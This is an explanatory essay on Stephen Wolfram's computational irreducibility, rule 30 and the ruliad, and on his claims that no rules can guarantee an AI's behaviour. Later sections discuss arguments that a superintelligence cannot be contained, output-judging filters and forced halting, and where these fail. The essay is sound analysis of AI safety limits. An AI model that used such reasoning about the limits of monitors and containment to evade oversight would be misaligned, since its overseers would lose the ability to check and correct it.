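# Wolfram's ruliad and computational irreducibility as claims about AI

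## What Wolfram means by computational irreducibility and the ruliad

Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if, in general, nobody can find its outcome with much less computation than it takes to run the process step by step. His ruliad is the single object that would result from running all possible rules, from all starting points, in all possible ways, without end. He bases several claims about artificial intelligence on these two ideas, including that no set of rules can guarantee how an AI will behave and that AI will never finish science.

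Wolfram is a physicist and computer scientist who heads the software company Wolfram Research and wrote *A New Kind of Science* (2002), a book on the behaviour of simple programs. In *What's the Future for Pure Math Research in the Age of AI?*, Wolfram (2026) recalls that people were already talking about machines making mathematics pointless in 1988, when he introduced Mathematica, the mathematical software he now calls the Wolfram Language.

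### Two cellular automata

Wolfram's idea of irreducibility grew out of experiments he ran in the early 1980s on cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that change in steps, with a fixed rule that sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its neighbours. In the simplest family, the cells form a single row, each cell is 0 or 1, and its neighbours are the cells immediately to its left and right. Three cells can take eight combinations of values, so a rule is a list of eight next values, one for each combination, and there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Wolfram numbers the rules by reading the eight values as a binary number.

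Rule 30 sets each new cell to left XOR (centre OR right). OR gives 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one of them is. Rule 90 is simpler still: left XOR right. Starting from a single 1 in a row of 0s, the two rules give these rows:

| Step | Rule 30 | Rule 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 111 | 101 |
| 2 | 11001 | 10001 |
| 3 | 1101111 | 1010101 |
| 4 | 110010001 | 100000001 |

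Rule 90 has a shortcut. Every second cell in its rows is always 0. Each remaining cell is the sum, modulo 2, of the two cells diagonally above it, as in Pascal's triangle. If these cells are numbered k = 0, 1, 2 and so on from the left edge, cell k at step t is therefore the binomial coefficient C(t,k) modulo 2. By a nineteenth-century theorem of Édouard Lucas, this is 1 exactly when t has a 1 in every binary place where k has a 1. At step 5 (binary 101), for example, cell 4 (100) is 1 and cell 2 (010) is 0. Finding a cell at step one million this way requires comparing only twenty binary digits, while running the rule that far takes about a trillion cell updates.

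The shortcut exists because repeated terms cancel. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) works through a close relative, rule 102, in which each new cell is the XOR of the old cell and its right-hand neighbour. After two steps, the middle cell has entered the sum twice and cancelled, leaving the XOR of two starting cells two places apart. The same cancellation happens at four steps, eight, and so on, so after 2ⁿ steps each cell is the XOR of its own starting value and that of the cell 2ⁿ places to the right, whatever the starting row was.

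Rule 30 lacks this cancellation because its formula includes a product of two cells. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) calls the three cells p, q and r and writes the rule as p + q + r + qr, modulo 2. Without the product qr it would be rule 150, which ordinary algebra handles completely. In rule 150, each value in the column beside the centre depends only on whether the step number, written in binary, ends in an even or odd number of zeros. With the product included, the expressions for later steps get longer and show no sign of simplifying. Nobody knows a shortcut to rule 30's centre column, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and has passed every statistical test of randomness that Wolfram has tried on it.

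### From equivalence to irreducibility

To get from rule 30 to a claim about nature, and eventually about AI, Wolfram needs a general principle, and he builds it on universal computation. This is a system's ability, given suitable input, to carry out any computation that any computer can. A laptop has this ability, within the limits of its memory, and Matthew Cook proved that rule 110, another of the 256 simple rules, has it too. Universality also brings limits, and the best known is the halting problem. No program can correctly decide, for every program and every input, whether the run will ever stop.

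The Principle of Computational Equivalence, which goes well beyond these theorems, is Wolfram's thesis that almost all systems whose behaviour is not obviously simple are equally sophisticated as computations. On this view, the weather, a brain and rule 30 are equally sophisticated, and nothing is more sophisticated than they are. In *What Ultimately Is There?*, Wolfram derives irreducibility from the principle. A predictor could in general find a system's result without running all the steps only if it were more sophisticated than the system, and if the principle holds, no predictor is. So for most systems with complicated behaviour, the only general way to find the result is to run the steps.

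It's not clear that this argument works. If "equally sophisticated" means universal, the principle concerns what a system can compute, while irreducibility concerns how quickly it can do so. Two universal machines can run each other's programs and still take very different times to answer the same question. Wolfram acknowledges in the prize essay that a system's universality does not determine how long a particular result will take to compute. He also expects rule 30 to be universal because the principle suggests it, but no one has proved this. Cook proved that rule 110 is universal by building a known universal system out of repeating structures visible in its pattern, and rule 30 shows no such structures.

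### What the theorems cover

A related theorem supports part of Wolfram's claim. Suppose a predictor forecasts the yes-or-no output of every program in much less time than the program takes to run. We can then write a program that runs the predictor on the program's own text and outputs the opposite of the prediction. This program finishes soon after the predictor does, so the predictor has either taken about as long as the program or got the answer wrong.

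The precise version is the time hierarchy theorem. In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) give the example of functions that a computer can compute in about n² log² n steps but that no program can compute in n² steps. They conclude that this limits prediction, because no general method can speed up a universal machine, which runs any program given to it as input, by more than a factor of roughly log² n.

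So irreducible computations exist, and no general method predicts all programs much faster than they run. But the theorem does not show that any given system is irreducible. For each proposed general shortcut, the proof constructs a program specifically to defeat it, which implies nothing about programs chosen for other reasons. Rule 90, for example, has a shortcut.

To ask whether rule 30 is irreducible, one needs a definition that could in principle be checked. Zwirn and Delahaye call an automaton irreducible if every program that computes its nth state, for all n, must write down along the way, in order, data from which some fixed converter can recover each earlier state with little computation. The computation for each conversion must become negligible compared with the average for one step of the most efficient step-by-step simulation. Requiring programs to pass through the exact earlier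 states would be too strict, because a program could use slightly altered copies and convert only the last one without taking a real shortcut. A definition that said only that no program is faster than the simulation would leave out the idea that any route to the answer must follow roughly the same path as the process itself. From their definition, Zwirn and Delahaye prove that no program can be faster than the most efficient simulation of an irreducible automaton by more than a constant factor, as Wolfram had claimed informally. Zwirn (2013) later refined the definition in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*.

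They leave it as an open problem to prove that any explicit object meets the definition, and they list rule 30, rule 110, the nth prime, n factorial, and 2ⁿ written in decimal as candidates. The last looks like a poor candidate, because repeated squaring, which the prize essay itself describes for powers of 3, can reach a high power with a fast multiplication algorithm in far less time than it takes to write out every smaller power. A process may seem to need all its steps only because nobody has yet applied the right shortcut.

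### The Rule 30 Prizes

In October 2019 Wolfram offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about rule 30's centre column. They ask whether the column ever becomes periodic, whether 0s and 1s occur equally often in the long run, and whether computing the nth cell requires effort that grows at least in proportion to n.

The last question is directly about irreducibility, but it sets the threshold at n, well below the roughly n² cell updates needed to run the rule. Wolfram calls the choice of n "somewhat arbitrary", and does not doubt that somebody could improve on n² a little by exploiting known regularities in the pattern. He strongly suspects that no method gets below n, and reports that his own attempts to train a neural network to predict the column failed. But he says a proof may be a long way off, because almost all known lower bounds for explicit computations are weak and come down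 to the time needed to read the digits of n.

All three questions were still open in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, the page of an amateur project working on the periodicity question. There has been partial progress. Erica Jen showed in 1986 that no two columns of the pattern can both become periodic. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, proved that no column settles down to a constant value from any finite starting row that contains at least one 1. Rule 90 behaves differently here too, because its centre column stays 0 forever if the starting row has a 1 on either side of an empty centre. Condrey's proof depends on the OR in rule 30, and it leaves open whether a column can settle into a repeating pattern of period two or longer.

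The first billion cells contain 500,025,038 ones and 499,974,962 zeros, which suggests but does not prove that the two are equally common in the limit. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) includes a short proof that if the starting row is random, every later cell is a 1 with probability exactly one half. The proof does not apply to the prize problem, which starts from a single black cell.

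The most concrete recent result on shortcuts excludes small devices of one kind. Rule 150's formula needs only a device that reads the binary digits of the step number one at a time and keeps track of a few internal states. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) shows that a device reading the digits this way, from the lowest upwards, would need at least 8,191 states to produce rule 30's centre column. That makes a tidy formula like rule 150's very unlikely. It does not exclude a larger device or a different sort of algorithm, and nobody has proved a lower bound as strong as the prize question asks for.

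The evidence that rule 30 is irreducible is like the evidence for many unproved beliefs in mathematics. People have failed for decades to find a shortcut, and there is no known reason to expect one. This is decent evidence about rule 30, but much weaker evidence about "almost all" complicated systems, because nobody has studied most of them nearly as hard.

### Pockets of reducibility

Wolfram holds that every irreducible process contains infinitely many pockets of reducibility, which are features that a shortcut can predict even though no shortcut can predict the whole process. For example, the motion of each molecule in a fluid may be irreducible while the flow of the fluid obeys simple laws. He calls these pockets an inevitable feature of irreducibility and uses them to explain how finite minds can have laws of nature at all. Science would be impossible if most of the world were irreducible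 in every respect, so its success is a reason to think that the systems scientists study contain pockets, but it does not prove that every irreducible process contains infinitely many.

Rule 30, at least, has infinitely many pockets of reducibility. In the table above, the last cell of each row is always 1 from step 1 on, and the cell before it alternates 1, 0, 1, 0. Each diagonal parallel to the right edge is a running total, modulo 2, of values determined by the two diagonals outside it, so its period is either the same as theirs or twice as long. Every one of these diagonals therefore repeats forever, and each is a pocket because its cells can be predicted without running every step.

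None of these pockets reaches the centre column, the one people care about. The centre cell of row n lies n diagonals in from the edge, and the diagonals' periods grow quickly. *Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler* reports that the 54th diagonal repeats only after 4,194,304 rows. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) gives formulas that find a cell on any fixed diagonal very fast once the formula is known, but the measured size of one such representation grows from 105 terms at the 20th diagonal to 64,939 at the 44th. We can therefore know that pockets exist, even infinitely many of them, without knowing whether one covers the question at hand.

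*Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) argues that irreducibility excludes prediction only by maximum standards. It may still be possible to predict an irreducible process approximately, or correctly most of the time, with little computation. The results above don't rule this out, because they all concern methods that return the exact state for every n.

### The ruliad

The systems described so far each follow one rule and have one history. The ruliad drops both restrictions. Wolfram builds up to it in *The Concept of the Ruliad* with an example from arithmetic, which starts with the number 1 and multiplies by every whole number at each step. Multiplying 1 by 2 and then by 3 gives 6, as does multiplying it by 3 and then by 2. Wolfram counts both results as one state, so the branches merge at 6 and the possible histories form a network. If he counted them separately, the histories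 would form a tree whose branches never meet.

He calls such an arrangement a multiway system. Its rules apply in every possible way, so histories branch, and they merge when they reach the same state. The rules can act on strings of letters instead of numbers. For example, one rule might replace A with AB and another replace BB with A. The string ABB can then become ABBB or AA, so history branches. At the next step, both ABBB and AA can become AAB or ABA, so the branches merge.

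The next stage is to apply all the rules of a given form, such as every rule that replaces one letter with two or two letters with one. The last stage is to apply all possible rules of every form to all possible starting states for infinitely many steps. The limit of this process is the ruliad. Wolfram holds that it doesn't matter whether one begins with strings, Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of a computer) or anything else, because the Principle of Computational Equivalence ensures that the outcomes will be equivalent. This claim about the ruliad therefore depends on the principle. He also admits that work on defining the limit mathematically has barely begun.

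Wolfram uses the term "rulial space" for a slice through the ruliad at one moment. Similar rules lie close together in this space, and the distance between two rules reflects how much computation it takes for one to emulate the other. An observer's senses, language and accumulated knowledge determine its position there. Wolfram places human minds that share a culture near each other, animal minds farther away and the weather farther still, and he places AIs in the same space. He was writing about rulial space in 2020, devoted an essay to the ruliad in November 2021, and restated the idea as a basis for metaphysics in February 2026.

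A person inside the ruliad is a computationally bounded observer, which means they can do far less computation than the system they observe and so see only summary features of it. Such an observer cannot follow the molecules in a gas, for example, and lumps together vast numbers of different arrangements that look alike. Wolfram thinks that people do the same with the whole ruliad, conflating its countless threads of history into one and experiencing a single world with definite laws.

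The most obvious objection to the ruliad is that an object containing everything explains nothing in particular. If physicists had found that gravity falls off with the cube of distance, the ruliad would have contained that too. Wolfram replies that an observer's limits determine which laws they find. In his view, any observer who is computationally bounded and believes that they persist through time must find general relativity, quantum mechanics and the second law of thermodynamics. Observers of a very different kind might find other laws.

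The reply is good if the derivation holds, since an observer with those two traits who found different physics would then count against the theory. But the reply depends entirely on this derivation, which is unfinished. Wolfram says he does not yet know all the details, and he cannot say why space has three dimensions, though he guesses that this too depends on the observer. Until somebody can check each step from "bounded and persistent" to Einstein's equations, I think it is right to press the objection, and the ruliad on its own predicts nothing. Shelton (2026), in *Wolfram's Ruliad Needs an Observer It Cannot Contain*, a critical essay on a personal blog, raises the separate objection that a complete set of rules still needs someone to see it. Wolfram would presumably reply that observers are parts of the ruliad, but this does not show which parts have experiences, or why.

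Wolfram calls it "just a hypothesis" that the ruliad describes the physical universe. He says the hypothesis would be false if the universe contained hypercomputation, meaning processes that an ordinary computer could imitate only by taking infinitely many steps, because the ruliad covers only ordinary computation. He adds that observers like us probably couldn't perceive any effects of hypercomputation, so it is hard to see how anyone could find out that the hypothesis was false in this way.

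## The claim that no rules can guarantee how an AI will behave

In March 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Wolfram published his fullest argument about what irreducibility means for AI. Wolfram (2023), in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, argues that nobody can set up a capable AI so that it is certain never to do anything bad. Wolfram Media, his company's publishing arm, listed an ebook reissue of the essay (2026) for the summer of 2026. The argument has four steps:

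1. An AI that is useful for hard problems draws on the full power of computation.
2. Computation of that kind is irreducible.
3. Nobody can therefore work out in advance everything the AI will do, so no rule, test or proof can exclude every bad outcome.
4. The only way to exclude surprises altogether is to make the AI's behaviour reducible, which means giving up some of its power.

Wolfram allows for exceptions, since an AI will have pockets of reducibility too. But he thinks irreducibility will get in the way of any attempt to prove that an AI will never do anything "crazy", under any realistic definition of the word. Tests can't guarantee it either, because an AI can pass all of them and still do something unexpected after an earthquake unlike any on record. He adds that nobody can prove such things about human leaders either.

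### From "no general method" to "no guarantee for this system"

The theorem closest to the third step is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program computes rather than how its code is written. If such a property is non-trivial, meaning that at least one program has it and at least one lacks it, no program can correctly decide for every program whether that program has it.

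The proof shows that a perfect safety checker could solve the halting problem. For any program P, one can write a new program that first runs P in a sealed simulation and then does something unsafe. The new program does the unsafe thing if and only if P stops. A checker that could always distinguish safe programs from unsafe ones could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which no program can do.

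This rules out a method that works for every program, but proofs about individual programs are still possible, and some are very easy. For example, a program could run rule 30 and print A whenever the centre cell is 1 and B whenever it is 0. Nobody knows a shortcut for computing the millionth letter, but anyone who reads the program can see that it will never print C.

The same method works for properties that people care about. Suppose an AI sets the dose of an insulin pump by a computation too complicated for anyone to follow, and a last line of code replaces any dose above 10 units an hour with 10. The pump will never receive a command to deliver more than 10 units an hour, whatever the AI computes. This guarantee limits what the AI can do without reducing its computing power, so it avoids the tradeoff in Wolfram's fourth step. But the guarantee is narrow, because 10 units an hour could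 be far too much for a patient who needs none.

Researchers were already arguing over the third step before Wolfram's essay. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues used computability theory to argue that strict containment is impossible for a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more intelligent than the most gifted people. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper in 2021, and many press summaries presented it as showing that complex AI can't be made safe.

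The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge answered within weeks with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). Its main point is that Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers are interested in particular ones. Similarly, Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

That objection is correct, but Alfonseca and colleagues had tried to block it by assuming that a superintelligence could run any program, on an input as complex as the state of the world. A machine that runs whatever program it receives is one particular program, and no method can decide for every input whether that machine will do harm. CSER replied that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, and that an intelligent system would in any case choose its subroutines for a reason. A person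 with pencil and paper can also carry out any computation, but we don't usually call people unpredictable in principle because of that.

The first part of this reply is less convincing now that developers routinely give AI agents a computer on which to write and run their own code. The second part may be true, but it isn't a guarantee. A better reply is that even an AI that can run any program may be unable to do certain things. The cap on the insulin pump holds no matter what programs the AI runs, as long as the AI can't change the cap.

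Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, accept that the containment paper does not rule out proofs about particular systems, and try to rule them out with a different argument. They argue that no intelligent system can know the result of its own deliberation before going through it. They conclude that no simple algorithm can predict whether an AI's behaviour will be safe, because a sufficiently intelligent AI could run the algorithm on itself and know the result early.

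Knowing that a decision will be safe is different from knowing what the decision will be. Someone choosing between pasta and ratatouille can be sure they won't choose poison, but they still have to deliberate to choose a dish. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* leaves a similar gap when it uses the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave irreducibly and unpredictably. Even if it does, some properties of its behaviour could still be predictable.

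### Building the guarantee in

If nobody can check an arbitrary AI, one response is to build only AIs that can be checked. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting from components with a proven property and combining them only in ways that preserve it.

The paper's simplest construction is a filter. A "judge" function looks at each input and the AI's output and returns true or false. If it returns false, the system discards the output and gives a fixed reply that the judge is known to accept. Every output of the combined system then satisfies the judge, however strange the AI is. The construction works for any AI that always finishes its computation.

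This can fail when an agent runs in a loop, feeding its outputs back in as new inputs, because it may never stop and the judge may never receive a final result. Melo and colleagues point out that a technique used in some reasoning models makes this worse by deliberately blocking the model's attempts to stop thinking and appending the word "Wait" to keep it going. They propose forcing the system to halt, for example with a counter that ends the run after a set number of steps. They also suggest giving the AI a utility function of the form U = R(s) − C(t), where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a penalty for running for time t that eventually exceeds any possible reward. This is weaker than a counter because it makes stopping the better choice only for an agent that actually maximises U.

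Halting is not quite enough either, because the inputs must also be limited in size, as they are in the paper's main example. Consider a program that takes a number n and outputs whether some other program P stops within n steps. It always halts, but deciding whether it will ever output "yes" means deciding whether P stops.

The paper acknowledges that the larger difficulty is writing the judge. A judge that examines outputs one at a time might approve a hundred actions that do harm only in combination. To catch that, it would have to predict what the actions will lead to in the world, which is again the problem Wolfram raises.

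### Predicting the large scale

Perhaps one can predict whether an AI will do harm without predicting its behaviour in detail. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for predictable large-scale behaviour in the 256 simplest cellular automata.

They use a method called coarse-graining, in which they group every N neighbouring cells into a block, give each block a single value, and look for a new rule that acts on the blocks. For every starting row, running the old rule for N steps and then converting to blocks must give exactly the same result as converting first and running the new rule for one step.

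Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. But if its cells are grouped into blocks of three, and a block counts as 1 only if all three cells are 1, the blocks follow rule 128, under which a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1 at the step before. So one can tell without running rule 146 that any finite solid stretch of 1s will shrink from both ends until it disappears.

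Israeli and Goldenfeld managed to coarse-grain 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and the versions of them that swap left with right or 0 with 1. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they say they suspect that the failures reflect only limited computing power. They also argue that almost any automaton can be coarse-grained at a large enough scale.

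The figure of 240 overstates how much is predictable. Many of these rules were simple to begin with, and a coarse version can be nearly as complicated as the original. One coarse version of rule 110 only reduces the number of possible block values from 64 to 63. Rule 110 is the only elementary rule they regard as proven irreducible, and they base this on its universality, a looser standard than Zwirn and Delahaye's definition. They did find a fully predictable coarse version of rule 110, but it is trivial. It tracks only the pattern 01010, which can't arise from any earlier row and so can appear only in the starting row.

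It is easy, though, to construct an irreducible system with a nontrivial predictable part. Israeli and Goldenfeld describe an automaton in which each cell holds a letter and a digit. The letters follow rule 110 and the digits follow rule 128, so anyone who ignores the letters sees only rule 128. The capped insulin pump is similar in that someone deliberately made part of it predictable.

A coarse prediction is enough for many purposes. For example, Rule 184 is a simple model of one-lane traffic, and grouping its cells in pairs leaves three values that show empty road, moving traffic and jams. A safety guarantee usually has to cover more detail. One molecule moving oddly makes no difference to the pressure of a gas, but a single command to a power station can cause all the harm, and averaging over many commands would hide that command.

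"Does nothing bad" therefore probably combines several features that don't all fall inside one pocket of reducibility. Some, such as never exceeding a dose or never writing to files outside a certain folder, are predictable because engineers can enforce them from outside. Others, such as never misleading anyone or never giving advice that ends in disaster, depend on how people and the rest of the world respond, and nobody has found a shortcut for predicting them. Wolfram's conclusion looks right for this second group, though he has not proved that no shortcut exists.

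### Shallow and deep computation

The second step of Wolfram's argument, that a useful AI computes irreducibly, fits badly with his own account of ChatGPT. In most neural networks, the input passes once through a fixed series of layers. Wolfram calls such computation "shallow", and writes that it can't show irreducibility unless data can be sent through again. He suspected that ChatGPT could in principle carry out any computation, because it uses the text it has produced so far as input, but only by writing at enormous length. In practice, he thought, its computation was almost all shallow. In another post that month, Wolfram (2023) reported that it could do non-trivial computations once it had access to his company's software.

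If this was right, irreducibility was not the reason nobody could guarantee ChatGPT's behaviour in 2023. Irreducibility concerns how long it takes to find the result of one run, and ChatGPT's runs were short. But a guarantee has to cover every possible input. A message of 100 characters, at 8 bits each, can take 2⁸⁰⁰ forms, and nobody could try them all, however fast the replies came. Melo and colleagues note that for a network with inputs of fixed size, whether it always satisfies a given judge is decidable but intractable.

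Newer systems feed data back through the model far more. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers and reads them back as it goes. Each piece of text still passes through a fixed number of layers, but the chain of dependent steps can now grow with the length of the text. Such a model could run rule 30 by writing out one row at a time, since each new cell depends on only three cells the model has already written.

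Theoretical results support this. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that transformers, the networks behind these models, can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, if they may write a number of steps that is polynomial in the length of the input. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a result by Schuurmans that a language model can simulate any Turing machine, at least if it can store data outside itself. An agent that writes and runs code doesn't need to do such computation in its own text, because it can use an ordinary computer.

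Wolfram's second step is therefore more plausible for the AIs of 2026 than for the one he was writing about. But a system that can compute irreducibly need not do so whenever it decides how to act. A model might run a long simulation to forecast the weather, yet use only a fairly shallow computation to refuse a request for help with a poisoning. It is an open question how much of the behaviour that matters for safety depends on irreducible computation.

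### What proofs about software cover

Formal verification means writing a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property, in a form that a proof checker program can check line by line. It used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most software. The AI company Anthropic worked with a firm called Theorem to write the proofs using Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported in October that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

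EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs covering 239 entry points for fuzz tests, which feed a library large amounts of more or less random data to see whether it crashes. The proofs show that the compiled programs exit normally, without a crash or a memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes. They cover roughly 2 to the power of 500 million possible inputs without anyone having to try them. The proofs assume a mathematical model of one type of processor and of the Linux operating system.

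These guarantees cover complicated programs that were not written with proofs in mind, and they count against the strongest version of Wolfram's claim, that with serious computation "you just have to wait and see". But producing them took a lot of work. Keles (2026) notes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that Claude wrote a billion lines in the proof language Rocq for this one project.

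The guarantees also don't depend on trusting Claude. Kleppmann (2025) had explained in *Prediction* that an unreliable AI is good enough for this work because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI has to try again. The proof checker is what Melo and colleagues call a judge, and people already know how to write proof checkers.

The project proves nothing about how Claude itself will behave. A neural network is a program too, so one can prove things about it, but a proof needs an exact statement, such as "exits without a memory error". The statement "gives no harmful advice" is not exact enough. Tolmach and Klaus, who write for a company that sells verification, make the same point about ordinary software in *The proof is in the spec* (2026). A checked proof covers only its own model and specification, and as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to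 prove.

### Writing down what we want

Wolfram doubts that anyone could supply such a statement for an AI's conduct. The blog post *Steven Wolfram on AI Alignment* (2023) reproduces part of his interview with the podcaster Joe Walker, who suggested that irreducibility must make a mathematical definition of alignment impossible. Wolfram agreed: "There isn't a mathematical definition of what we want AIs to be like." But his reason had little to do with irreducibility and concerned disagreement about values. If someone proposes that AIs should be like people, others object that people have all kinds of problems. Irreducibility wouldn't prevent a definition in any case, since "this program eventually stops" is well defined even though no program can decide it in general.

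Wolfram's essay also makes a more technical argument, treating ethical principles as axioms. Gödel's incompleteness theorem applies to any consistent list of axioms that a program could write out and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic. It shows that some statements can be neither proved nor refuted from such a list, and adding axioms never removes every gap. Wolfram infers that any set of principles for AIs will leave some ethical questions unanswered, that finding an answer may take a proof of unbounded length, and that no finite set of patches will fix this.

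The analogy with Gödel's theorem is weak. A list of rules can give an instruction in every case if it ends with a default, such as "if one minute of reasoning from these rules does not settle the matter, ask a person". The instruction may be bad, for instance if a car has to brake within the minute, but the theorem is about whether a system has answers, not whether they are good. Rules for conduct usually fail much earlier, because people apply words like "harm" differently.

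Wolfram still thinks that people will need an AI constitution, an agreed set of principles for AIs that run much of the world. He would like it to be written mostly in a precise computational language, though he expects some terms to remain fuzzy and to depend on examples. However carefully people draft it, he argues, it will have consequences that nobody foresaw. In human law, people patch such problems with new statutes and precedents. If AIs run everything autonomously, this kind of patching isn't possible, because an AI that is following its constitution cannot tell that a bad result is a bug. Letting the constitution evolve by itself wouldn't help, since nobody could predict whether it would evolve in the right direction.

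Anthropic already uses a document it calls a constitution for Claude, which differs from Wolfram's in that it is written in ordinary language and Anthropic publishes and revises it. Melo and colleagues describe the training method, Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises its own outputs against a set of principles and learns to give better ones. The model doesn't derive its actions from the principles as a mathematician derives theorems, so the Gödel argument doesn't apply to it. For the same reason, the principles don't guarantee how the model will behave, and what it learns from them may not carry over to situations its training didn't cover.

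Whether a constitution can be patched therefore depends on who controls the AIs, and irreducibility doesn't settle that. A developer who can retrain or withdraw a model can patch at least the mistakes that somebody notices in time. Wolfram's warning applies to a world in which people have given up this control. It also applies in part to Anthropic's revisions, since a new version of the document doesn't change an existing model until Anthropic trains on it, and nobody can prove beforehand what that training will produce.

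## The claim that AIs will form an ecosystem with no single winner

Wolfram expects AIs to make many of the world's decisions directly, because they will be cheaper than people or because people will be too slow. But he thinks no single AI can permanently dominate the rest. His picture of rulial space underlies this view. In that space, the minds most like ours are nearest to us. He places an AI trained to do human-like things close to people. But an AI in general is just a computational system, so it could be anywhere in the space and might do things that people can't do or even think about.

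### Cat island

In *Generative AI Space and the Mental Imagery of Alien Minds* (July 2023), Wolfram tried to give this picture some experimental content. He used an image generator of the Stable Diffusion type, trained on a few billion images from the web. It starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a numerical encoding of the user's request. Wolfram asked for "a cat in a party hat".

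In this setup the possible pictures form a space of 2304 dimensions, and the cat in its hat is one point. As Wolfram moved away from that point, he got stranger and stranger cats, then some hats without cats, and finally abstract patterns. He calls the region of recognisable cats "cat island" and the space between such islands "interconcept space". Images from interconcept space are statistically similar to pictures on the web, but most show nothing that people have a word for. Random points gave him textures, faces that were not quite right and a surprising number of headless torsos, presumably because the web has so many fashion photographs.

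Wolfram estimates that each island fills about 10⁻⁶⁰⁰ of the whole space. That fraction, which makes human concepts sound extremely narrow, is so small largely because the space has so many dimensions. In 2304 dimensions, a ball with 55 percent of the radius of a larger ball fills roughly 10⁻⁶⁰⁰ of the larger ball's volume.

He then altered the network itself, which has 391 modules and nearly a billion numerical weights. Setting all the weights in one module to zero sometimes changed only the cat's expression, but other modules mattered more. Without the first or last module, the network produced pure noise. He saw no obvious connection between a module's place in the network and the effect of removing it. When he added randomness to every weight, one percent at a time, the cat gradually faded away.

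Wolfram treats each altered network as a mind at a different place in rulial space, and asks how much of the concept of a cat survives in it. He judged this by eye, though he suggests that a trained classifier would do it better. A bigger problem is that he made his alien minds by damaging a working one, and he compares the changes to strokes, tumours and drugs. People worry about alien AI that is both strange and competent, but random damage only makes a network strange.

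### What the distance measures

Distance in rulial space is supposed to reflect how much computation emulation takes, but Wolfram's experiment measures how far he changed the weights, and the two can differ greatly. If someone swaps two neurons in a layer, together with all their connections, many weights change but every output stays the same.

Neither measure shows how capable a mind is or whether it is friendly. A distant system need not be less sophisticated than we are. The weather is far from us but, on Wolfram's principle, no less sophisticated. A system close to us could still be hostile. The generals of two armies at war share most of their concepts, which is part of what makes them dangerous to each other.

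Wolfram goes beyond the ordinary observation that AIs may think unlike us by arguing that a translator between any two minds must be possible, because all sophisticated computation is equivalent. But the translator would probably have to do an irreducible amount of computation, so minds like ours could translate only some features of what an alien mind produces. Wolfram presents this interesting claim alongside the ruliad, but it comes from the Principle of Computational Equivalence and one could make it without the ruliad. Researchers would need a way to calculate a particular AI's distance from us to say how alien it is, and Wolfram offers his experiment only as "a promising first effort".

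### Bigger minds

Two years later, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, Wolfram asked what a brain with 100 trillion neurons could do that ours, with about 100 billion, can't. He thinks a bigger mind would occupy a larger region of rulial space. It would have more concepts and more working memory, which holds only five to seven items in human adults. Human languages have perhaps 30,000 common words each, while today's neural networks can already contain millions of internal patterns that act somewhat like concepts.

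For Wolfram, a useful concept corresponds to a pocket of reducibility, so a mind with more concepts can predict and control more of the world. People learned to fly helicopters, for example, but they couldn't manage quadcopters, which need too many adjustments at once, until digital controllers took over most of those adjustments.

Wolfram also argues that full irreducibility would "ultimately overpower" a mind of any size. A mind that covered the entire ruliad, he says, would no longer have a single thread of experience, and so would not be a mind like ours. The description of a podcast interview with him, Into the Impossible's *Are Humans Smart Enough to Understand the Universe?* (2025), says that even superintelligent AIs may meet hard computational limits.

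In this essay, Wolfram suggests that the Principle of Computational Equivalence does not rule out an AI far above us. He says there would be little to discuss if the question were about computation in general, but brains do a more limited kind of computation, in which size matters. He compares a person facing a much bigger mind to a dog that overhears a conversation about philosophy and catches only the occasional "sit" or "fetch". People also decide where dogs live, even if the two are equivalent as computational systems.

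### AIs as a second nature

In the 2023 essay, Wolfram expects a "civilization of AIs" to operate much as nature does. People can't follow every process in the atmosphere, but they have found enough regularities to live with the weather. With AIs, people would likewise observe only summary features and might find large-scale laws, perhaps closer to psychology than to physics. Surprises would still occur, such as "some strange AI analog of a hurricane or an ice age", and people would have to arrange their civilisation so that such events didn't fundamentally matter.

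Wolfram points out an important weakness in the comparison between AIs and nature. Our ancestors evolved alongside nature for billions of years, and our senses and brains are good at finding its pockets of reducibility. We have no such history with AIs, so at first they may be much less predictable to us than nature is.

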